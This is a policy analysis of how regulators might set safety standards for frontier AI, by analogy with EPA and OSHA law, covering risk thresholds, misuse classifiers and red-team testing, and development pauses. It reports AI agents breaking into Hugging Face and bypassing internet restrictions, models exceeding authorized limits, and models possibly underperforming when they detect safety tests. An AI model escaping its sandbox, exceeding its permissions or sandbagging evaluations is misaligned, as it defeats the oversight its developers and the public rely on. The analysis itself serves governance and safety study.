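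Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explained how a ceiling might work. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. The developer would estimate the risk before a large training run or a release. If the estimate was above the limit, the developer would add safeguards and estimate again.

Regulators of other dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that one plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Regulators agree less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly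 chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

They did not propose a number for AI, but they found that regulators usually choose one by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry's limit or doing a cost-benefit analysis. A health-based mandate would rule out the cost-benefit analysis, but the other two methods indirectly account for benefits too. People accept the danger of driving because cars are useful, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear plants with coal plants because both generate electricity. An agency that copied the aviation limit would also adopt a judgment about the value of flying.

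In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The table compares his limit with two others adapted from existing regulation, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

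| Basis for the limit | Allowed chance of extinction a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No person's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in a million, a common limit | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 8–80 |
| Same expected deaths as a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |

The limit on each person's risk is the loosest because it ignores that everyone would die together. The strictest limit applies the principle from *Ethyl* literally by lowering the allowed probability in proportion to the number of deaths. The two differ by a factor of eight million, and neither toxicology nor computer science can settle which is right.

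The agency would also have to decide what the ceiling covers. If ten developers could each create a 1-in-a-million risk, the total would be about 1 in 100,000. US rocket-launch regulators faced a similar problem and replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for a public process like the one that produced the aviation figure.

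### Repeating the lead calculation

EPA set its 1978 lead standard by starting with a harm to children and working back to a concentration in air. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they define expected yearly harm as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that difference by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for vetted customers and potentially higher for a model that anyone can download and modify.

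| Step | Lead in air | AI-assisted cyberattacks | AI-assisted biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Over 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of a child's blood | $1 billion in added damage a year | More than 50 deaths in one incident |
| Who is exposed | Children aged one to five | Potential victims anywhere, depending on who can use the model | Civilians anywhere |
| How harm rises with the dose | Each microgram in air adds about 2 to blood | Simulated attacks, plus assumptions about real ones | No usable estimate |
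| Harm from other sources | 12 micrograms | About $500 billion a year | Almost no modern cases |
| Margin | 99.5 percent of children protected | Not set | Not set |

Choosing which harm to limit is the easiest step, because state laws already define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion only as a rough benchmark, since the laws apply it to a single incident, while their model totals the damage from a year of attacks.

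There is some evidence on how harm from cyberattacks rises with capability. Researchers test models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. No model before 2026 completed it. In tests published by mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Results improved with more computing and had not leveled off at the largest budget tested, so a model that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one.

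Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage. To keep that damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would allow. These figures assume that attacks without AI cost the world $500 billion a year, but plausible estimates range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the added damage would still be about $13.6 billion a year.

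The estimate is weaker than this suggests because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm. They also did not count AI's help to defenders, although about 73 percent of the estimated damage comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defenders use AI most effectively. If defenders stopped all of those attacks, $18.25 billion in damage would remain. The calculation supports closer scrutiny of public releases, but it cannot give an agency a precise limit.

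For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to set a number. Deliberate attacks are so rare that researchers cannot check an estimate of *N*, *P* or *h* against experience. An attacker also has to succeed at several stages, and AI may help much more with some than with others. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at planning, 2 percent at laboratory work and 5 percent at delivery. The chance of completing all three is then 0.05 percent. If AI made planning certain to succeed, that chance would double to 0.1 percent, but if AI instead raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 20 percent, it would rise tenfold to 0.5 percent.

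The tests suggest that AI helps more with knowledge than with whole attacks. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts. But a RAND study found that teams using an earlier generation of models produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, participants who wrote protocols with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. Opus 4.5 raised the ratio to 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2.0, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small, and that a model that recognizes a safety test may perform below its ability.

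The fixed allowance for other sources is the hardest part of the lead calculation to apply to AI. AI developers often measure "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use different baselines, including the world before AI, their own last model and competitors' models. If each new model adds 5 percent to the risk left by the one before, ten models raise the total by 63 percent, though each developer can say its own contribution was small. An agency could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular year.

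The agency would need a wide margin of safety to cover this uncertainty. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues suggest one way to build it in. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack as a range, and a computer would combine those ranges in thousands of simulations. Stronger safeguards would apply if the 90th-percentile estimate of the increase in an attacker's chances, which is high but still plausible, passed a chosen limit. This resembles EPA's choice to protect 99.5 percent of children instead of the average child. However, experts have not yet produced the estimates needed for the hardest stages.

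### Using expert opinion instead

Even this much modeling is impossible for the danger that AI systems escape human control. An agency would have to rely mostly on what experts believe, and they disagree widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals that range from less than 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy).

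Most of these estimates exceed every limit in the extinction table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent as of March 2026, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. Spread over 75 years, 3 percent is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or 400 times the loosest limit. If LeCun's estimate covers the same period, its upper end is about 1 in 750,000 a year, which is slightly above the loosest limit and more than 100 times the looser end of Russell's range. So an agency could reject the pessimists' figures and still conclude that AI exceeded these limits.

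But it would need a reason to treat the figures as evidence. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, researchers asked attendees a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording and date were different, but the gap shows how much the result depends on who answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least worried. That could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

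### Why developers measure capability instead

Because risk is hard to estimate, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before the developer adds safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use a risk limit to help set these thresholds but rely mainly on the capability tests, which are more dependable than risk estimates.

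EPA's lead standard also used a substitute, limiting lead in air rather than damage to children. But EPA had measured roughly how much lead in air raised lead in blood, whereas AI developers have no comparable figure linking a test score to deaths. A capability threshold leaves out how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can access it and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues note that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict. It could also make one too lax, for instance if a moderately capable model reached many more attackers than its developer expected.

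The thresholds' wording is also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that, read literally, its threshold for help with novel weapons would cover "many models already". Anthropic rejected that reading because it did not match the risks the threshold was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. One developer may also have no threshold for a danger that another's policy covers. In April 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

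Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum. A model would need stronger safeguards if, with a fixed computing budget, it completed the simulated attack often enough to show statistically that its success rate was above zero. An agency could enforce this rule without estimating deaths or dollar amounts. The agency would still need a way to show that this level of ability was dangerous, or the rule would be stricter or looser than safety requires.

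Their threshold for AI that automates AI research is a very indirect substitute for a measure of harm. It applies when a model causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months. Faster progress could leave less time to prepare for new dangers, but the threshold includes no estimate of how much danger the faster progress adds.

### A ban until safety is shown

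An agency that cannot estimate the risk could refuse permission until someone else shows it is low. The clearest proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, a public letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025. The statement, printed in full in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's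 *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

In the 1980 lead case, Judge Wright refused to make EPA wait for doctors to agree before it protected children. The Statement's demand for consensus reverses that rule by making developers wait for scientists to agree before they build. When scientists disagree as widely as they do about AI, the burden of proof decides the outcome. The Statement does not explain how to measure consensus, so a small group of critics might keep the ban in place indefinitely. Requiring public support goes beyond a health-based mandate, because people could reject a safe system for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs.

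Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would go further by making the ban permanent, so proof of safety would not lift it. It covers systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, this could include a system that equals people at many office tasks but endangers no one. Once the bill's pause on other advanced systems ended, developers would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

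### The case for and against

Supporters can argue that a health-based limit would spare an agency the very difficult task of estimating a future model's benefits, such as cures for diseases or economic growth. A developer also could not justify a dangerous release by promising large benefits. If the law also required developers to prove safety, an untested model would stay off the market, unlike an untested chemical under the original Toxic Substances Control Act. A health-based mandate does not by itself put the burden of proof on developers, since EPA has to support its air standards with evidence. Congress would have to assign that burden separately, as it did with PCBs.

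A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after spending billions on a model. But Koessler and colleagues warn that such a limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, use outside assessors or ask different experts about separate stages of an attack. The agency might need to make its own estimates, which would require information about attackers that developers do not have.

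Many people also find the present odds of an AI catastrophe intolerable by ordinary standards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is persuasive if the 1-in-10 estimate for AI is roughly right. But regulators have much better grounds for estimating the risk from aircraft, because engineers can test parts and investigators can study crashes.

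Opponents can answer that an agency has no principled way to set a limit without a dose-response curve, which here means a measured relation between capability and harm. Every increase in capability might add some risk, so a mandate to protect the public leads toward prohibition, just as it leads toward zero for an air pollutant with no safe level. Under *Whitman*, an agency could still choose a limit above zero, but it would have to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable without mentioning benefits. It might hide that choice behind technical language, as critics accused EPA of doing with ozone and soot.

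The lost benefits may include safety. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers exploit them, but it can also help defenders fix them before attackers do. An agency that ignores the repairs may ban a model that would make computers safer, but counting them means weighing benefits, though only benefits to safety. Congress could allow this by telling the agency to consider a model's net effect on deaths and injuries. The agency would still have to ignore higher incomes and convenience, but the mandate would lose much of the simplicity that makes a health-based limit attractive.

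A national ceiling also cannot control risks from models built elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race to superintelligence would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. This limit is serious, but it applies to all four kinds of mandate, and a domestic rule would still reduce the risk from domestic developers.

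### Would the evidence justify acting at all?

Before setting a health-based standard, an agency would normally have to make a trigger finding. Today's evidence would probably satisfy the precautionary test in *Ethyl*, where Wright accepted EPA's case against leaded gasoline without proof of harm, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. An agency could cite the simulated attacks, the virology scores, and the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI had treated some models as having crossed their lower biological thresholds as a precaution. Critics could cite the RAND study and the weak results of later trials, but under *Ethyl* the agency needs only a rational basis for its decision, even if the evidence is disputed.

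Loss of control is a closer case. A court might compare it with the asbestos-like fibers in *Reserve Mining*, where an unproven medical theory was enough because the possible harm was severe. Or it might treat estimates that range from almost zero to almost certain as the "hunches or wild guesses" that Wright said could not support a rule. The agency would have a better chance by showing how particular model behaviors could lead to a loss of control than by relying on an average of survey answers.

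The significant-risk test in the benzene ruling would be much harder to meet, because the agency would have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The agency might show this for ordinary cybercrime, where it has records of losses and repeatable tests of models. But the $67.9 billion estimate would not prove a catastrophic risk, because most of the total comes from small attacks, and Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any one of them would cause $1 billion in damage.

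For biological weapons and loss of control, the agency would probably fail to show a significant risk. The survey median of 5 percent is 50 times the benzene plurality's 1-in-1,000 example of a significant risk, but it is based on opinions rather than data. The plurality let OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, so better trials and expert panels could eventually be enough for biological weapons. OSHA met the test in 1987 with a longer follow-up of workers who had already breathed benzene, but an agency regulating biological risks from AI could not get that kind of evidence until attacks had happened.

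## A feasibility or best-practice requirement for frontier AI

A health-based limit on catastrophic risk depends on risk estimates that nobody can yet make well. Under a feasibility mandate, an agency would ask what developers can do and afford, while a technology-based mandate would have it ask what the best developers already do. Both questions are easier to answer than how likely a catastrophe is, because companies publish some of their test results and revenue figures.

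### What the safeguards can do

Misuse classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards. They are programs that scan conversations with a model and stop replies that would help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic's newest published design has two stages. A probe that uses very little compute measures the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The system then combines the scores from both stages to determine whether to stop the reply.

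Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared this design with three earlier ones. They paid people to attack each system and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production queries refused |
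|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of a conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newest system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first published version added 23.7 percent. Anthropic also compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or 1 harmless query in 2,000, with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for the first version. But the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073 percent, so the clearest gain from the new design is that it needs less computation.

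The gain in protection is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the previous generation's rate they would have found about four, so luck may explain some of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, accept that no defense is perfectly robust. Experts outside the paid program found attacks on the third system in the table that worked across the whole set of questions.

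Other developers also screen traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how OpenAI runs a fast topic classifier on its GPT-5 reasoning models and sends suspicious cases to a second model. It also describes how Google DeepMind uses probes to catch people misusing Gemini for cyberattacks.

An agency could show that classifiers are technologically feasible under OSHA's test, which requires only that a typical firm be able to meet the standard in most of its operations. The D.C. Circuit (2017) has accepted results from an industry's most advanced plants as proof of feasibility.

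That test works better for dust than for attacks on AI models. A mill that controls dust in 95 percent of its operations has protected most of its workers, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. Anthropic's first classifiers let 4.4 percent of test attacks through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have an almost 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close a suspicious account, but the agency would still need to measure how often repeated attempts succeed, as well as the average success rate per attempt.

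Classifiers also give no protection once someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief can run the model without the classifiers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could stop the most capable state hackers. RAND expected the top level to need years of further research. An agency could require whatever level the most secure developer had reached, but to require the top level, it would have to predict that engineers could reach it by a deadline.

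Outside evaluation is the easiest safeguard to require. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers, which would cost about $350,000 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. But evaluation finds weaknesses without fixing them, so it is mainly useful for enforcing another requirement.

### What developers could afford

OSHA presumes that a standard is affordable if it costs less than about 1 percent of a firm's revenue and 10 percent of its profit. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026), so the revenue limit for a standard would have been $470 million a year. By the end of October, the run rate was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), which would raise the limit to $810 million. That limit rose by 72 percent in about five months,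 while OSHA takes almost eight years on average to write a major standard.

The result of the profit screen depends on which measure of profit the agency uses. In one earlier rulemaking, OSHA used firms' ordinary income statements. By that measure Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, largely because bonds that convert into its shares rose in value, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Its operating loss was only $693 million, but the screen sets the spending limit at 10 percent of profit, so any loss leaves it without a usable limit. In the third quarter Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent on revenue of $16.8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. If that quarter's adjusted profit held for a full year, the screen would allow about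 $740 million in annual spending.

Anthropic's newest classifiers would pass the revenue screen. The company earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing that quarter, so computing took about 59 percent of revenue. If the classifiers added 1 percent to the whole computing bill, they would cost 0.6 percent of revenue. At the 23.7 percent that the first version added, they would cost about 14 percent. Both figures are too high if the bill includes training, which needs no misuse classifier. An agency that had judged classifiers by the first version could have rejected a safeguard that became cheap about a year later. OSHA similarly overestimated the cost of making cotton mills cleaner.

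Turning away customers can cost a company more than buying equipment. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that trained models on Claude's answers. Before subtracting any savings on computing, a rule that made Anthropic drop all these customers would cost it at least five times what the revenue screen allows.

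The screen also fails for a company with no revenue, because 1 percent of its revenue is zero. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, has found a similar gap in the FRONTIER Act. A research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid the licensed verifier because it had not yet sold anything. A feasibility mandate would need a separate test for such a company, perhaps based on its development spending.

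### When an industry is about five firms

OSHA must show that an industry would survive a standard, though it may let a badly run company fail. This distinction made sense for cotton mills, but it makes less sense for an industry with very few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at only five to ten.

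If one of five developers closed, a court might well find that the rule had damaged the industry's competitive structure, which OSHA's test also protects. The finances of the weakest developer would then limit how strict the rule could be for everyone. If the agency asked only whether some frontier developer would survive, it could justify almost any rule short of a ban, since a company like Google can pay for AI from its other businesses.

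It is also unclear what has to survive. A developer that could not train new models could keep selling its existing ones, at least for a while. An agency might count that as survival, but the developer would say the government had abolished its industry.

The usual reason for protecting an industry is also weaker for frontier AI. Driesen defends the limit on feasibility mandates because mass closures take away people's livelihoods, but Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the past year, which implies a workforce of only several thousand. The effect on customers is a better reason. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, so a sudden closure would disrupt many other businesses. But most of them could switch to a competitor, unless the rule had closed the competitors as well.

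### A floor set by the best developers

A technology-based mandate avoids predictions about survival. The agency would test every developer's safeguards in the same way and require each developer to match the best. This requirement would matter because the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varies more than a hundredfold, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They proposed a minimum standard that developers could meet with methods their competitors already use.

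Comparing developers is harder than measuring what comes out of a pipe. Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments between some of their tests, so even one company's results are not strictly comparable with each other. An agency would need to standardize the questions, the number of attempts and the testers' skill. It would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a developer could otherwise get a perfect score by blocking everyone.

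The floor is unstable because there are so few firms. For small groups of plants, EPA sets the floor at the average of the best five, and with only five developers that average would cover the whole industry. If their safeguards let through 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 percent of a standard set of attacks, the floor would be 13.6 percent.

| Change | Floor if EPA's rule averages all five | Floor if the best developer sets it |
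|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 1% |
| The weakest developer improves from 40 to 10 percent | 7.6% | 1% |
| The best developer leaves the market | 16.8% | 2% |
| A new attack raises the best developer's rate to 15 percent | 16.4% | 2% |

In the second row, the floor falls by almost half even though none of the leaders has improved. In the last row, a single discovery loosens the averaged limit just when attackers have become more dangerous. A fixed minimum like the one Timm and colleagues propose would be steadier, but someone would have to choose it and keep it up to date.

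Companies might also hold back on safeguards. If the best developer's record sets the floor, that developer has to match it with every later model, including models that are harder to protect. It might therefore stop improving its safeguards once they were good enough, or stop publishing its methods. Five companies can also agree to hold back more easily than fifty, as the largest carmakers allegedly did over emission controls. On the other hand, a developer that has already paid for good safeguards gains when its rivals have to pay for them too. Setting the floor at the average reduces the incentive to hold back for the leaders, who pass comfortably, but not for companies near the average.

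Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that their developers often cannot monitor use, and that users can remove the safeguards. If the agency applied the same floor to everyone, it would effectively ban open-weight frontier models. If it put them in their own group, as EPA does with different kinds of plant, even the best performer in that group might have few safeguards for others to copy. The agency would have to decide whether the benefits of open models justify a weaker standard, which it could not do by surveying existing practice.

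Ball and King both object to fixing technical standards in law. King argues that criteria suited to today's models will become misguided or irrelevant, and prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He would let developers opt in to certification by competing private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The fall in classifier costs supports their concern about speed, because a regulator on EPA's schedule for toxic air standards could take up to eight years to review a rule. The concern applies less to a rule that limits successful attacks without specifying which safeguard to use. A larger problem with Ball's plan is that a developer with weak safeguards could decline certification and risk being sued.

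### The risk that remains

The main weakness of both mandates is that they require only what developers can do, which may be too little. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the best safeguards cut that chance by 30 percent. A developer that installs them complies, although the remaining chance is 7 in 10,000. If the next model is ten times as dangerous and the safeguards are no better, the developer still complies, although the remaining chance is now 7 in 1,000.

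OSHA accepted a significant remaining risk to workers when it set its benzene limit at the lowest feasible level. But each leukemia death was a separate event, and workers could wear respirators in addition to other controls. Nobody has an equivalent protection against an AI system that escapes control.

Safeguards are also weakest against models that act in ways their developers did not intend. Classifiers address misuse by people, but the first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have acted in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and doubts that they will ever solve the problem perfectly.

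Supporters of a feasibility mandate could answer that a developer can always choose not to release a model. OSHA could not tell a mill to stop spinning cotton, because that would close the mill, but an AI developer sells several models and can survive without one of them. On this reading, "to the extent feasible" could require a company to withhold a dangerous model if it could stay in business by selling its others. The argument is good for a single release but weaker for a whole generation of models, on which a developer's future revenue depends.

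Congress could also add a second step, such as EPA's later review of the residual risk from toxic air pollution or the EU AI Act's requirement that the remaining risk be "acceptable". Either would again require estimating harm, and a review years later would be of little use if a catastrophe happened first.

### No further until a result is shown

A technology-forcing requirement would address inadequate safeguards by letting developers advance only once they had better ones. The law might forbid a developer to train or release a model past a set threshold until the developer had demonstrated a specified safety result. The developer could take as long as it needed, unlike the carmakers, who had a deadline. If engineers failed, the dangerous model would stay off the market, whereas a missed car deadline usually meant more pollution.

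Technology-forcing laws have worked best when there was a measurable target and a promising line of research. For misuse, both exist. A law could require, for instance, that independent experts spend 2,000 hours searching for an attack that works across a set list of dangerous questions and fail to find one. Recent improvements in classifiers suggest that some developers could meet such a target for a time. For loss of control, no agreed test yet shows that a system is safe, and a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Without a credible way to pass, a loss-of-control requirement would in effect be a ban, and critics would describe it as one.

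Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training compute has become a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that spends extra time reasoning, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's SB 1047. King wants officials to be able to lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which they can now only raise, and to cover models that do well on chosen tests of dangerous ability. A limit on training adds another problem, because the agency can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It would have to predict the model's behavior from an earlier one, which is similar to EPA's forecasting for cars but harder.

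The threat to block a model also has to be credible, unlike the threat to shut down the carmakers. AI developers employ far fewer people than carmakers, but Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and the other parties include several of the country's largest companies. A narrow exception would help, as it did when EPA let carmakers begin with converters in California. An agency could allow a release to vetted customers while keeping the public release on hold.

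### What developers have already stopped doing

Developers paused some of their own work in 2026, which gives an agency better evidence than forecasts about what they can bear. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

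OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The company paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

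Anthropic's results are some evidence, though limited, that developers can afford short pauses. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the quarter that included its pause, and PYMNTS reports that the company made its second adjusted profit in a row. But the pause covered only part of its training, and revenue in one quarter mostly reflects models trained earlier.

A longer pause could cost much more. Anthropic's run rate grew by $34 billion between May and October. If a two-week pause set that growth back by two weeks, the company would earn about $3 billion a year less, or four times what the revenue screen allows. It could survive that, but a pause of a year or more would be harder to survive. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year. That is more than its present revenue, so it needs to keep growing or finding investors.

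Competition limits what a company will do alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses alone can lose customers to rivals that continue, and the danger remains if those rivals build the same thing.

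An agency should therefore not treat the longest voluntary pause as the longest feasible one. If all American developers had to stop at the same point, none would lose customers to another, and each could sustain a longer delay than it would choose alone. Foreign developers would still gain, so the agency would have to estimate how quickly they could catch up. The August pauses also show that competition does not always prevent developers from pausing, since Anthropic paused some of its training six months after it gave up the pledge.

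## A cost-benefit test for frontier AI

Feasibility and technology-based mandates do not determine whether the remaining risk is worth accepting. The FRONTIER Act would require a judgment on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No verifier has applied this test yet, so any worked example has to use invented numbers.

### Working through the definition

Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits over its lifetime, and a verifier values each death at $12 million, as in the vapor example. If a catastrophe would kill *N* people with probability *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *N* × $12 million. The break-even probability is the *p* at which this loss equals $200 billion.

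| Catastrophe | Loss if it happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $612 million | None, because the model passes even if the deaths are certain |
| 1 million deaths | $12 trillion | 1 in 60 |
| 340 million deaths, about the US population | $4.1 quadrillion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | $96 quadrillion | 1 in 480,000 |

The answer depends heavily on which catastrophe the verifier counts. If the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected loss is $12 billion and the model passes easily. If it has the same chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is $96 trillion, 480 times its benefits. A model certain to kill 16,000 people would also pass.

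A verifier should add up the losses from different catastrophes, since the U.S. House of Representatives bill refers to a model's "catastrophic risks" in the plural. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of $120 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $96 billion. The model would pass with either risk alone but fail with both. However, the bill counts only "foreseeable and material" risks. If the verifier judged the extinction risk immaterial because its probability is only one in a million, it would leave out the $96 billion and the model would pass.

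The bill does not set a value for a life, and $12 million is a questionable choice for extinction because it is based on what Americans will pay for small changes in their own risk, while many of the people at risk live in much poorer countries. But even at $1.2 million a life, the break-even probability for extinction would be 1 in 48,000. Yann LeCun's estimate for AI as a whole is less than 1 in 10,000, so even by his estimate the probability could be several times too high to pass the test.

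### A test of totals

At a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, the model passes because its benefits exceed its expected losses by $80 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would avert $60 billion in expected losses, but the developer would not have to install it because the model already passes. The table adds two more safeguards, each of which costs $20 billion and halves the remaining risk.

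| Safeguards | Total cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $120B | $80B |
| First | $1B | 0.5% | $60B | $139B |
| First and second | $21B | 0.25% | $30B | $149B |
| All three | $41B | 0.125% | $15B | $144B |

A rule that maximized net benefits would require the first two safeguards but not the third, which costs $20 billion and averts only $15 billion in harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have no reason to recommend any of the three, because the bill has verifiers recommend corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation, and this model already meets those levels.

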